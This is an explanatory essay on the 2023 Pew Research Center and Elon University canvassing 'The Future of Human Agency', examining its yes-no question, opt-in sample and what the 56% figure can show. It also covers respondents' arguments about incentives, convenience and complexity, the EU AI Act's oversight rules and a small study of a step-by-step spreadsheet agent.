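# "The Future of Human Agency": the 2023 Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassing of experts

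## The question, the people who answered it and what the 56% can show

In the summer of 2022, two American research centers asked more than 10,000 experts and other interested people whether, by 2035, AI systems would let people easily control most of the decisions that technology helps them make. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Anderson and Rainie (2023) published the result in *The Future of Human Agency* on 24 February, along with respondents' reasons, which fill most of the report's 173 pages.

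Lee Rainie directed internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that runs opinion polls and takes no positions on policy. Janna Anderson, a professor of communications, directed the Imagining the Internet Center (now the Imagining the Digital Future Center) at Elon University in North Carolina. Elon's center helped conceive the study and collect and analyze the answers. The 2022 study was the 15th in the two institutions' "Future of the Internet" series. They call each one a canvassing, meaning that they invite chosen people to give their views and do not claim that the respondents represent any wider group.

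The report uses "human agency" to mean, roughly, a person's right or ability to make decisions in their own interest, including choices outside the limits that companies or governments have set. The question's phrase "tech-aided decision-making" seems to cover any decision that a digital system informs, recommends or makes. The organizers did not say which decisions count, and several respondents noticed.

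### The question

Respondents first read a short introduction, which appears on the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*. In it, the organizers praised the internet's effect on human capabilities, said that AI would continue those advances, and observed that people were already handing some decisions to digital tools. They then wrote that some people worry humans will "turn the keys to nearly everything," including life-and-death decisions, over to technology, while others argue that designers will make more room for human input, so that people stay in charge of the parts of their lives that matter most to them.

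The question that followed was "By 2035, will smart machines, bots and systems powered by artificial intelligence be designed ..." Respondents had to choose between two predictions, a "yes" option that these systems "WILL be designed" this way and a "no" option that they "WILL NOT be designed" this way (capitals in the original). Survey researchers call this a forced choice because it leaves no room for "both", "it depends" or "don't know".

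The organizers then asked an open question about why humans "will or will not be in control of important decision-making" in 2035. They left out the words "designed" and "easily" from the earlier question, and changed "most" decisions "relevant" to people's lives to "important" ones. They also suggested further topics, including which key decisions machines would mostly make and which should require direct human input. Many of the written answers respond to this looser question, so they do not always explain the respondents' earlier votes.

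### Who answered

The web form was open from 29 June to 8 August 2022. (Elon University's announcement of the study, *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, gives the dates as 28 June to 22 August, probably by mistake.) The organizers started from a list of names built up over earlier studies, including one from 2003 on people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. They also wrote to officials, company staff, members of the bodies that run and standardize the internet, civil society groups, and university faculty and graduate students. They encouraged everyone on the list to share the link, and Pew Research Center acknowledges that this may have produced a "snowball" effect. The respondents are therefore an opt-in, nonrandom sample, meaning that they chose to take part and were not drawn at random from a defined population.

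Of the 540 respondents, 342 explained their answer in writing. The percentages for occupation also have a base of 342, and the head counts in the table are those percentages multiplied by 342.

| Primary area of interest | Share of the 342 | About how many people |
|---|---|---|
| Professors or teachers | 37% | 127 |
| Futurists or consultants | 15% | 51 |
| Research scientists | 15% | 51 |
| Advocates or activist users | 9% | 31 |
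| Other | 8% | 27 |
| Technology developers or administrators | 7% | 24 |
| Entrepreneurs or business leaders | 5% | 17 |
| Pioneers or originators of the internet or online tools | 4% | 14 |

Among those who answered demographic questions, 73% were in North America. Three quarters of the 321 people who gave their gender identified as male.

The typical respondent was an academic in North America, and respondents who teach law, communication, political science or bioethics appear throughout the written answers. Calling the group technologists would be misleading, although the organizers' own description of it starts with "technology innovators and developers". Developers and administrators make up 7% of those who stated an occupation, and adding the internet pioneers and all the entrepreneurs brings the total to 16%, or about 55 people. Some of the professors and research scientists also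 work in computing, but the categories do not separate a computer scientist from a scholar of media history.

Even calling all the respondents "experts" is a little generous. Pew Research Center says the invitations went to experts "and members of the interested public". *Anonymous Responses* (2023), Elon University's page of unsigned answers, describes the respondents as "Internet experts and highly engaged netizens". This doesn't weaken their arguments, but it matters if the 56% is cited as the view of the people who build AI.

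The methodology page first gives 540 as the number of people who responded to at least one question in the canvassing, and a few paragraphs later as the number who responded to the yes-no question. Both can be true only if everyone who took part answered the yes-no question. If some skipped it, the percentages are based on fewer than 540 answers. The published figures don't show whether anyone did.

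### What the arithmetic allows

If all 540 respondents voted, about 302 said no and 238 said yes. (Because the percentages are rounded, the number of no votes could be anywhere from 300 to 305.) If 33 people, or 6% of the respondents, had changed their answer from no to yes, the majority would have said yes, 271 to 269. That many people could plausibly have read the question a little differently.

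The 56% applies to the 540 people who responded, and it can't be reliably extended to a wider group because they chose whether to take part. Nobody knows whether people with strong feelings about autonomy, or people who sell AI products, were more likely to fill in the form. If the organizers had drawn the 540 at random from a defined population, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 540), or about 4.2 percentage points, and one could say with fair confidence that between 52% and 60% of that population would answer no. The formula assumes random selection, so it does not measure the uncertainty that comes from people choosing whether to respond.

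The share of all invitees who would have said "no" could be far from 56%, because most of them never answered. In the simplest case, exactly 10,000 people received an invitation and all 540 respondents were among them, which leaves 9,460 nonrespondents. If all of the nonrespondents would have said yes, the "no" share of the whole list would be 302 in 10,000, or 3%. If all of them would have said no, it would be 9,762 in 10,000, or 97.6%. Neither extreme is believable, but on the unremarkable assumption that the nonrespondents would have split evenly, the "no" share falls to 50.3%, barely a majority. Some respondents probably got the link from a friend, in which case fewer than 540 invitees answered and the possible range is even wider.

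The 56% is the share of respondents who answered no, not the probability that humans will lose control. Respondents did not say how confident they were. If everyone in a group had put the odds of losing control at 51 in 100, all of them would have answered no, while a group of 56% firm pessimists and 44% firm optimists would have produced exactly the figure that Pew and Elon published. The vote therefore does not show whether respondents were doubtful or convinced, but their comments express a lot of doubt.

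### What "no" and "yes" could mean

The question has several parts, and respondents had to decide what each one meant before choosing an answer. Many of the comments that Anderson and Rainie printed show them doing this.

The phrase "designed to allow" covers even a kind of control that hardly anyone uses. Barrett Caldwell, a professor of industrial engineering at Purdue University, expected just that. He predicted that by 2035 people will have the option of controlling important decision-making technology, but that most will leave it alone unless using it is easy and cheap, much as they now accept default privacy settings because the license agreements are too complicated to read. Two respondents could both accept this forecast in every detail and still give opposite answers, which would cancel out in the totals. One could answer yes because the option will exist and somebody will have designed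 it, while the other could answer no because an option behind pages of legal text does not let anyone "easily" be in control.

For example, an anonymous research scientist who works on human-machine systems wrote that AI systems will indeed be "designed" to let people be in control, but that people will often not understand how, or will choose not to bother. Read literally, that is a yes, but Anderson and Rainie placed the comment in their chapter on those who expect systems not to allow control.

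The word "easily" was important to other respondents too. Ebenezer Baldwin Bowles, an activist and blogger, saw it as the problem with the question. People might have control, but a non-expert dealing online with government agencies, banks or medical providers would not find it easy to exercise. Claudia L'Amoreaux, an education and internet consultant who voted no, thought the two words that mattered were "designed" and "easily". L'Amoreaux thought societies have a real choice about design, citing European data protection law as proof, but that the outlook for easy control in 2035 was poor.

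The organizers asked about "most" decisions but did not tell respondents how to count them. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave the example of an alarm clock. He thought there was a case for saying that the clock controls the person it wakes, and also for saying that the person is in control because they set it. David Weinberger of Harvard's Berkman Center mentioned cars that brake for an obstacle without the driver's input. This is a matter of life and death, and most drivers want the car to do it. If each such event counts as one decision, then routes, spelling corrections and film recommendations will far outnumber everything else, and people can usually override the system in those cases, that is, reject or reverse what it does. A respondent who gave more weight to decisions with larger consequences would think instead about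 loans, bail and diagnoses, where overriding the system is much harder.

Decisions "relevant to their lives" include those people make and those others make about them. Stephen Downes, of the National Research Council of Canada, listed credit ratings, insurance rates, criminal trials, job applications and taxes. People may be able to influence these outcomes, but they have never controlled them, with or without AI, so it is unclear whether a credit refusal in 2035 should count as a loss of control. Downes doubted that a human should even be able to override it. Andre Brock, who studies race and digital media at Georgia Tech, objected to the phrase "key decisions" in the follow-up question. Brock wrote that it makes people think of buying a home or choosing a partner, when the decisions to worry about are the banal ones that institutions make about people, such as whether a police officer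 stops a Black driver.

The word "humans" is also ambiguous, because some humans could be in control while most are not. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer and civil liberties activist, saw an "excluded middle" in the phrasing. It contrasted technology being in charge with people being in charge of their own lives, and left out the case where a small number of people use the technology to run everyone else's lives. Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, made the same point when he asked the organizers whether they meant the decisions of billions of people displaced by climate change or those of a couple of hundred thousand executives.

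The 2035 date also led at least one optimist to vote "no." Doc Searls, a co-founder of the consumer group Customer Commons, believed that people will succeed in building tools that give them full agency online, but he thought it would probably take until after 2035.

### Complaints about the format

Some respondents objected to having to answer yes or no. One was danah boyd, the founder of the Data & Society Research Institute and a researcher at Microsoft, who wrote that "the forced-choice, yes-no format of this survey question constrained my agency". boyd argued more broadly that some systems already take decisions away from people and others never will, and that what needs studying is who has power over whom.

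Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered "both" and said designers will give individuals more agency in some systems and less in others. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thought the accurate answer was that "either is possible and what we do today will determine which it is". These are sensible positions, but the form had no option for them. Anderson and Rainie list the expectation of both more and less agency as one of the three main themes on the "yes" side. The 44% therefore seems to include a number of people who would have chosen a middle option if there had been one, and the "no" side may well include some too.

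Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, suggested what is probably the most useful fix for the question by dividing it into "two completely separate questions". Crowley thought it entirely possible that AI by 2035 could assist with decisions in most fields while leaving people meaningful input, oversight and a veto, but was "not confident at all" that the people who make these tools, or pay for them, would build them that way. A single yes or no answer combines the first question, which is about engineering, with the second, which is about incentives. Downes divided the question in a similar way, into whether such technology could exist, whether some of it will, and whether most technology will be like that. Downes thought the technology would exist but doubted that people would get to use it.

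The vote measures what respondents expected about control, not whether they thought control was worth having. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, complained that the question "Is this a good thing for humans?" was missing. Marcus Foth, a professor of informatics in Australia, hoped that the people now in charge would lose control of important decisions by 2035, because they have governed the planet so badly. In the anonymous answers that Elon University published, a policy professional at a large AI initiative imagined recommendations so good that people simply follow them: "We are in control, but the value of that control has decreased radically." Taken literally, that answer is a yes, but it is not optimistic. The 56% therefore should not be read as a count of pessimists, or the 44% as a count of optimists.

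Pew Research Center's methodology page adds to the confusion by reporting that 56% "selected" the negative option but that 44% said they "hope or expect" that systems will allow control. The word "hope" was not in the option. A person who voted yes out of hope made no forecast, and may even have expected the opposite. The phrase may just be loose wording, since Anderson and Rainie write in the main report that the 44% "agreed with the statement". But if the organizers used "hope" because they saw it in the comments, the share of respondents who predicted human control is lower than 44%, by an amount that nobody can determine.

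### What the authors claimed

Most of this would not surprise Anderson and Rainie. They repeatedly call the canvassing "nonscientific" and warn that the results represent only the people who responded and are "not projectable to any other population". They also report that many respondents expected both good and bad consequences for human agency. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the web version of the report, goes further, stating that the "quantitative numbers alone do not tell the story" and that the purpose of the yes-no question was to draw out written answers.

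That is a good reply to boyd and Templeton. A blunt question makes people commit themselves and then explain, and the complaints about its wording are among the more illuminating things in the report. The reply is a weaker defense of the percentages, which the report still places near the front and which are easier to quote than 173 pages of comments. The percentages show only that several hundred well-informed people considered the matter in mid-2022 and did not agree. The word "split" in the report's subtitle is a fair description of that result, but "most experts believe" would overstate it.

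The canvassing closed several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so respondents were writing before most people had used a capable chatbot. A few discussed the image generator DALL-E 2 and GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. According to Elon University, many of the answers assumed that generative systems like these would be part of daily life within a decade. But respondents' examples of tech-aided decision-making were often satellite navigation, recommendation feeds, credit scores or voice assistants.

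Before publication, Anderson and Rainie put their question to ChatGPT, asking for three conversational paragraphs with examples, and printed the output, dated 1 February 2023, in a box. The answer was a qualified yes, describing human control by 2035 as "highly likely". It listed adjustable privacy settings, explanations and human overrides as the means, and cited Alexa and Google Home as evidence of the trend. The last paragraph allowed that some industries might prefer systems that act without human intervention, for efficiency or safety, and that much would depend on developers' priorities and on regulation. The prediction rested largely on the claim that it "will be important for developers to prioritize user control", but the importance of user control doesn't show that developers will prioritize it.

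## The arguments for and against people keeping control

Respondents argued most about whether developers will have any reason to prioritize user control. Anderson and Rainie sorted the written answers into six themes. Those who expected people to lose control wrote that powerful interests have little incentive to protect it, that people prefer convenience, and that AI systems are too complex for their users to direct. Those who expected people to keep control wrote that societies have always adapted to new technology, that customers will demand control, and that people will have both more and less control in the future.

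### Incentives

According to Anderson and Rainie, the largest share of respondents based their argument on the interests of the companies and governments that own and run digital systems, though the report gives no number. For example, the people who decide how a credit-scoring model works answer to the organization that uses it, and the people it scores have little say. Ben Waber, the chief executive of the analytics company Humanyze, pointed out that this has been true for decades.

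The next premise is that these organizations gain by steering people. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation based in Washington, accepted that a well-made system could in theory help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but suspected that most of the systems people get will come from entities "that have an interest in steering people's decisions in particular ways." Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, added that real control would mean showing users how a system works as well as what data it holds, which would expose the company's intellectual property. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at American University, argued that part of AI's social function is also to help powerful institutions avoid accountability for the results of their decisions. By 2022 they had already handed decisions about loans, bail and health care to black-box algorithms,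 whose reasons the people affected cannot see.

If all this is right, organizations will not build in user control unless something forces them to. Gary Marchionini, dean of the information school at the University of North Carolina, said that full control would let people manage every flow of data in their homes, so companies like AT&T and Apple would have to let customers limit a profitable business. He saw "little incentive for the platforms to give up such control without regulation," and expected progress to come from smaller products such as Freedom, an app that blocks services its user wants to avoid.

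Respondents who expected people to keep control thought that either customers or the law would force companies to let them. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that people will not use a system that fails to improve their lives, so its maker will not be able to sell it. Probably the best example came from an anonymous telecommunications policy expert, who pointed out that most American cars have automatic transmissions, but many of these let the driver shift manually because buyers value the option.

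Atkinson's reply works when the person affected is also the customer, as a car buyer is. A loan applicant isn't the customer, because the bank buys the scoring software, and the bank may be happy with software that applicants can't argue with. Marti Hearst, who heads the information school at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that tools for setting bail or judging teachers will take no input from the people they judge, because that "is not in the interests of those imposing the decisions on others." The reply therefore doesn't apply to Sinnreich's examples. Even real customers may not ask for control. Peter Rothman, a lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, noted that satellite navigation weakens people's ability to find their way. A better design might avoid this, but nobody sells one because users are satisfied with what they have.

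Some experts expected laws to help keep people in control. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade laws would set high standards for human oversight of AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety, and that systems falling short "will be shut down." Adam Nagy of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was more cautious. He expected the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, to demand closer monitoring of higher-risk uses, and thought companies might find it easier to follow the European rules elsewhere too. Both forecasts fit the theme that societies adapt. Anthony Patt, a policy professor at ETH Zürich, wrote that when there is a problem people "eventually come together to solve it," though that might not happen by 2035, the year the canvassing asked about.

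So far Rotenberg and Nagy are about half right. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and on paper Article 14, which deals with human oversight, is close to what the optimists hoped for. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit, education and policing. Companies must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively while they are in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

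As of December 2026, however, these oversight duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how companies can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026). The duties themselves did not change, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Unless lawmakers move the dates again, the rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for about seven years by the start of 2035, so the delay only slightly weakens the forecast.

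Andrew Nachison of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition raised a more serious problem in 2022. He allowed that new laws might give people more insight into how an algorithm decides on their mortgage or insurance. But "transparency is not the same as agency," and they would still have no power over the decision. The AI Act does go beyond transparency, since it requires that somebody be able to override the system. But the organization using the system, such as a bank, appoints that person, who works for it or answers to it. Article 14 also doesn't generally require anyone to review each decision. The Act offers the rejected applicant a right to an explanation, and the EU's older data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to step in.

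The incentive argument holds up fairly well. Marchionini said companies would have to be compelled to give people control. Europe has decided to compel them, but mostly to give control to the organizations that use AI. Even those organizations may not exercise it. Nagy warned that the human in charge might "simply serve as a rubber stamp," and whether that happens depends on how people respond to a machine's advice.

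### Convenience

Paul Jones, the emeritus professor from North Carolina, expected people to mostly ignore the override, even if it existed and worked. He compared Google with the CD-ROM databases of the 1990s, for which people learned to write elegant queries. Searchers can still override Google's defaults, but "all evidence shows they don't," which Jones attributed to a general tendency to take the path of least effort. The habit grows stronger because people trust automation more the more often its results please them.

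Roff expected the same when more is at stake. Roff wrote that studies of how people work with machines show that humans "become pretty lazy when it comes to being vigilant over the technology." They trust it too much and may not recognize when they need to step in. Rakesh Khurana, a sociologist at Harvard, gave the example of drivers who follow GPS directions even when they sense they are going the wrong way.

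The argument is that overriding a system takes effort, people avoid effort, and a run of good results makes checking seem even less worthwhile. People then lose control without anyone taking it from them. Khurana also weakened this argument a little by remarking that people have always relied on scripts and unexamined assumptions, and that whether these come from society or from an algorithm seemed "a difference of degree, not kind." If so, people who follow an algorithm in 2035 may have about as little control as their grandparents had.

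John L. King, a professor of information studies at the University of Michigan, doubted that the effort of keeping control is unavoidable. When a website asks to use cookies, visitors can accept and get what they came for, or refuse and get less with more work. Those who benefit from acceptance make it easy, King wrote, and will resist anything that makes refusal easier. On this view, keeping control is inconvenient partly because others have an incentive to keep it that way.

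Chris Labash of Carnegie Mellon University agreed that people will hand many important decisions to AI, but expected them to "keep the decision of what decisions to offload." Jane Gould, the founder of DearSmartphone, described a family trip from Switzerland to England. Gould was fine with the car's navigation system choosing the route and the charging stops, but would not want AI to choose the destination. Gould admitted that some people will ask Google where to go on holiday, but thought even they would keep control of other important choices.

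Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, gave the best reason for expecting people to keep control of some decisions. He argued that AI can answer routine questions, such as whether a radiology image shows a tumor, and will make the answers more consistent. Unique decisions often involve great uncertainty or disagreement about values, and a person who handed one to AI would find it harder to justify the outcome and could get into trouble for it. This argument is convincing for Sloman's example of going to war, but much less so for his example of what to watch on television tonight, since nobody has to justify that choice and recommendation feeds already shape it.

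Gould's example works because the choices handed over, a route and some charging stops, are minor, but small choices can still matter. John Lazzaro, a retired computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that granular decisions are "where the true power of being human lies." Lazzaro struggled to keep a personal voice with all of Gmail's writing aids switched on. When wildfire ash turned the sky over San Francisco red-orange in 2020, smartphone software that adjusts photos toward what a sky should look like made the color impossible to capture, even though the phone's owner had decided what to photograph and when.

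Labash's reply has a different gap. To decide sensibly what to hand over, people need to check how well the system does the job, and Jones and Roff say they skip that check. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong advice from an AI system. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two relevant papers. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" features, which make people think before they accept a recommendation. The features reduced overreliance, but participants preferred the less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues described overreliance as depending on how people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Overreliance fell when explanations made the advice easier to check, but people accepted the AI's advice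 when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth.

So Roff's word "lazy" is a little unfair. People check more when checking takes less effort, and a company that wanted its users to supervise its product could make supervision easier. The preference that Buçinca and colleagues found is a bigger problem for the optimists, because Atkinson expected customers to reject systems that don't serve them, but these participants preferred the systems that served them worse.

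### Complexity

Good intentions and diligence won't help much if nobody can check what a system does. Jonathan Grudin, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote that "our sense of control is increasingly illusory." In one of his examples, Google's algorithms had removed 150,000 videos, turned off comments on more than 600,000 and pulled advertising from nearly 2 million. Grudin called this a great service overall but said thousands of false alarms would go uncorrected. If 99% of the decisions were correct, the removals alone would include 1,500 mistakes, and someone would have to look at every removed video to find them all.

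In another of Grudin's examples, an algorithm's error dropped a store from Amazon, and people could not understand or fix the problem. In a third, a personnel system applies a rule where it shouldn't, and the manager finds it too much trouble to contest, even if valued employees leave. Only the Amazon example is about opacity. The Google example is about volume, and the personnel example is the convenience argument applied to a workplace.

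Alan Mutter, a consultant and former Silicon Valley chief executive, found it difficult to see how the public could control a system when most people are unlikely to know who built it, how it works, what data it relies on, how its makers trained it or whether someone has manipulated it. Control may not require that much knowledge. Michael Dyer, an emeritus professor of computer science at UCLA, observed that people drive cars without understanding how they work, and expected people to stay in control of such "products of convenience" in 2035. But Dyer expected them to keep losing control of the large systems that technology companies and governments run.

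Ben Shneiderman, a pioneer of research on how people use computers, argued that automation can increase without reducing human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus, shutter speed and color balance, while the photographer chooses the composition, the zoom and when to take the picture. His cautionary example was Boeing's 737 MAX. Its designers trusted an automated flight system so completely that they did not tell pilots it was there, and they gave pilots no control panel for turning it off. Shneiderman considered this one important factor in the aircraft's two crashes.

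Michael Wollowski, a computer scientist at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, said a good AI assistant would take over habitual decisions, ask for confirmation before anything with a large impact, and learn what each user considers large. The user could override any decision for any reason, and the assistant would then replan, much as a navigation system does. Wollowski was describing what designers need to do if they want people to accept these systems, not predicting that designers will do it.

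Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, predicted that AI would support rather than replace human judgment in decisions with critical consequences, because anyone who knows enough to build these systems also knows how hard judgment is to replace. But Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote that the accepted goal among AI developers is to match or exceed human performance, and that this leads "inexorably to the diminishment or replacement of human agency."

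The spreadsheet study by Sabouri and colleagues, which cites the Pew and Elon report in passing, is a small test of whether Wollowski's kind of assistant helps. AI agents for spreadsheets usually take an instruction, do the whole job and return a finished sheet, with their assumptions hidden in its formulas. The researchers built PISTA, a Microsoft Excel add-in that divides the job into steps. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it shows an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and the user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them as a separate branch and keeps the original version for comparison.

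Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent without these features. Each task had five scored parts.

| Measure (average) | PISTA | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Length of each prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

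Participants also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They sent fewer prompts with PISTA, averaging either 3.18 or 2.19 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 4.00 for the other agent.

These results give some support to Shneiderman and Wollowski. Participants understood the agent's work better and could correct it with less effort. But they did not complete noticeably more of the task, and about half of it remained unfinished or wrong with either agent. They still trusted PISTA more, which Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge was because they had been present while it worked, not because it was more accurate. As a result, one participant felt less need to check thoroughly, which is what Roff warned about. Only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that displays the formulas. With so few people and one-hour sessions, this is weak evidence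 at best, but it suggests that a design can increase the feeling of control more than it improves the outcome.

PISTA also suits a job that belongs to one person who has time to pause, and nobody could pause over each of 150,000 video removals. For systems like that, Shneiderman recommended audit trails, independent oversight and open reporting of incidents, so that people can investigate failures afterward. These measures are a kind of human control, but they don't give control to the person whose video was removed.

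### More control for some people, less for others

Many "yes" voters expected only some people to gain control. Anderson and Rainie made this their third "yes" theme and noted that quite a few "no" voters also expected broad inequalities to continue. Giacomo Mazzone of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction expected progress only in countries whose rules are based on respect for human rights. Mazzone thought automated systems elsewhere would serve either the regime or corporations, and in the United States probably corporations.

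Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen, found a similar contrast in grocery stores. In Norwegian and Swedish villages, surveillance cameras let small shops open without staff or stay in business. Amazon's Fresh stores in the United States had hundreds of cameras and a full staff, and the only benefit to customers was skipping the checkout. Mike Silber, a South African attorney, expected automated decisions to help some people, banks and governments to impose them on others, and a third group to remain outside the technology.

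The experts who expected people to keep control agreed with the pessimists on a good deal, particularly on incentives. Cindy Cohn, the executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected that "some humans will likely be in control of important decision-making for themselves," but that their control would depend on the power they already have. She expected machines to make many decisions about marginalized people, who would have little say. Sarita Schoenebeck, who directs a research lab on online life at the University of Michigan, expected some people to be in charge of some automated systems by 2035 but was "not confident that most people will be." The two forecasts are nearly the same, but Cohn's appears in the report's chapter on people who expect humans to keep control, and Schoenebeck's in the chapter on people who don't.

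## What respondents thought 2035 would look like

Cindy Cohn and Sarita Schoenebeck made nearly the same forecast but appear in opposite chapters, partly because respondents used the word "control" for several different powers. This is clearest in the longer essays Anderson and Rainie printed, whose writers had room to describe particular decisions and who would make them.

### What "control" can mean

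Stephen Downes expected that in 2035 people would normally still make the final choice of groceries, vacations and videos, but from a menu that AI had designed mostly around the seller's needs. Sellers might also use AI to charge each customer a different price, based on an estimate of what that customer will pay. Russ White, an infrastructure architect at Juniper Networks, pointed out that people often ask for help narrowing their options. Most want a dating app to cut the candidates down to a manageable number, but not to pick their partner. They may not realize that whoever arranges the shortlist can influence their choice.

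An applicant whom the bank turns down needs a way to get the decision reversed. Clifford Lynch, the director of the Coalition for Networked Information, expected overrides to exist but thought some people would find them much easier to get than others. A judge can reject a computer's bail recommendation, and a doctor can reject its diagnosis. But this takes time and carries risk, so it often happens only when the person affected is important or persuasive enough to get somebody's attention. David Weinberger added that a doctor who overrules an accurate system and turns out to be wrong could face a lawsuit.

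People can also choose to hand over a decision, as Chris Labash expected them to. Weinberger argued that this "can itself be a proper use of autonomy," and gave the example of cruise control, which holds a steady speed better than he does. The argument is persuasive as long as the driver can take the decision back. Lynch complained that designers usually let people hand over either the whole decision or none of it.

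Neil Davies, a British network engineer, was concerned with what happens after a bad decision. An army can court-martial a commander who put troops at risk for the wrong reasons, but if an algorithm gave the order, Davies asked, "where do you go to get justice?" He had some hope that insurers would help, because they will not want to cover an autonomous system unless they can quantify its risks.

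### Cascio's three scenarios

Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, thought three scenarios would exist side by side in 2035.

In the most common scenario, people wrongly believe they control important decisions. Cascio attributed this to missing options rather than to rogue AI or evil programmers. People would be completely free to choose among the options they were given, but some would be missing, perhaps because the system treated them as obviously wrong, its makers found them hard to turn into code, or it failed to gather the right information. The loss may be minor if people can still choose something the system didn't offer. If they can't, or don't realize that they can, Cascio thought partial agency might be little better than none.

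In a less common scenario, people know they are not in control and prefer it. Cascio considered humans terrible at complex and long-term decisions. A society might come to trust machines more after ignoring a few warnings that proved correct, or after machines did better in controlled comparisons. Cascio thought such trust would be unwise with the systems of 2022, but that a lot could change in a decade. He wrote that advocates would say corporate rules and regulations already produce outcomes that nobody chose.

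In the last scenario, very few people control important decisions, probably with help from wearable AI. Cascio saw early signs of this in military communications, which now make it easy to pass a yes-or-no decision up to a senior person, so fewer people make life-or-death choices.

Suppose a couple compares mortgages on a website and picks one, unaware that the site left out a small lender whose terms did not fit its form. They would probably answer yes to Pew and Elon's question, while someone who knew about the missing loan would answer no. If the site had an obvious way to look beyond its list, yes would be the better answer.

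In the second scenario, the couple lets software choose the loan, and the bank lets software decide whether to grant it, because everyone has seen it do better than people. Taken literally, the question gets a no here, though nobody is complaining. But if the couple could take their choice back whenever they liked, the system would allow them control that they don't use, which sounds more like a yes. In the third scenario, a few executives with powerful AI set the terms for every applicant in the country. A literal-minded respondent could say yes because humans are in control, but no seems the fairer answer because the couple has no part in a decision that matters a great deal to their lives.

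Cascio also described scenarios for 2045. In one, hardly any AI remains, either because people have rejected it or because climate disaster has cut off the power and parts it needs. In another, machines make the big decisions more wisely than people did, with good results. In the bleakest, a handful of human-AI hybrids, perhaps including a digital copy of a past dictator, hold most of the power. Cascio did not give odds, but he expected some muddling through in every case.

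### Which humans?

Most of the essays locate the threat in other people using AI rather than in AI with aims of its own. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, thought existing power structures were more likely to take control of AI from the start than AI was to take control itself. Seth Finkelstein, who ruled out a "grand AI in the sky," compared autonomous weapons to landmines. A landmine "decides" to kill without any human involvement, and armies have used landmines for decades because the people who benefit are not the people who get hurt.

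Paul Saffo, a longtime Silicon Valley forecaster, described something like Cascio's first scenario but thought the owners of AI systems would bring it about deliberately. He wrote that AI will always work for someone, and that its owners will have it give people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity." He gave the example of Uber, whose algorithms, he said, calculate how high fares can rise before customers walk away and how little the company can pay drivers before they refuse to drive. The example illustrates the incentive argument well, since the software serves its owner, but it is a poor illustration of unnoticed captivity because customers who walk away have noticed the fare.

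J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, predicted that people in 2035 would ask which humans are in control, rather than whether humans are in control at all. They would also ask whether those humans understand what their systems do and whether anyone holds them responsible for failures. danah boyd went further, arguing that the question is who has power over whom, and that asking which decisions are automated "misses the point." Many workplace tools, for example, are designed on the assumption that managers should have power over workers. On this view, technology makes some futures easier and others harder without determining which one happens, and people can resist, though resisting may be harder on them.

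Andre Brock's essay applies this to routine decisions institutions make about people. Besides police stops, Brock mentioned a medical professional who misdiagnoses a patient because of race or economic status. He expected automated decisions in 2035 to resemble the "robo-signing" of foreclosures, in which companies approve papers in bulk without properly checking them. But he noted that police stops and diagnoses already depend on human input, and he was uncomfortable with how people make them now. Human oversight of the machine won't solve the problem if human judgment is part of it.

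Sam Lehman-Wilzig, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, expected people to keep control of their private lives but lose it in public life. Companies would compete to sell personal AI "partners" that adapt to each user's values. People would gladly let AI run public policy autonomously once they were fairly sure it was no more biased than human policymakers. Lehman-Wilzig noted that many people throughout history have been happy to leave important decisions to God, a monarch or experts. A respondent who counted decisions might answer yes to the canvassing's question about human control in this future, since private choices far outnumber public ones.

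Lehman-Wilzig's prediction about public policy depends on bias being people's main objection to how they are governed, and it probably isn't. People also disagree about what governments should do, and an unbiased system would still have to favor one side. Gillian Hadfield, who was more optimistic than most about democracy, wrote that machines making such decisions would need to earn the respect of losers as well as winners. Elections and courts are meant to earn that respect now, and Lehman-Wilzig did not explain how an algorithm would.

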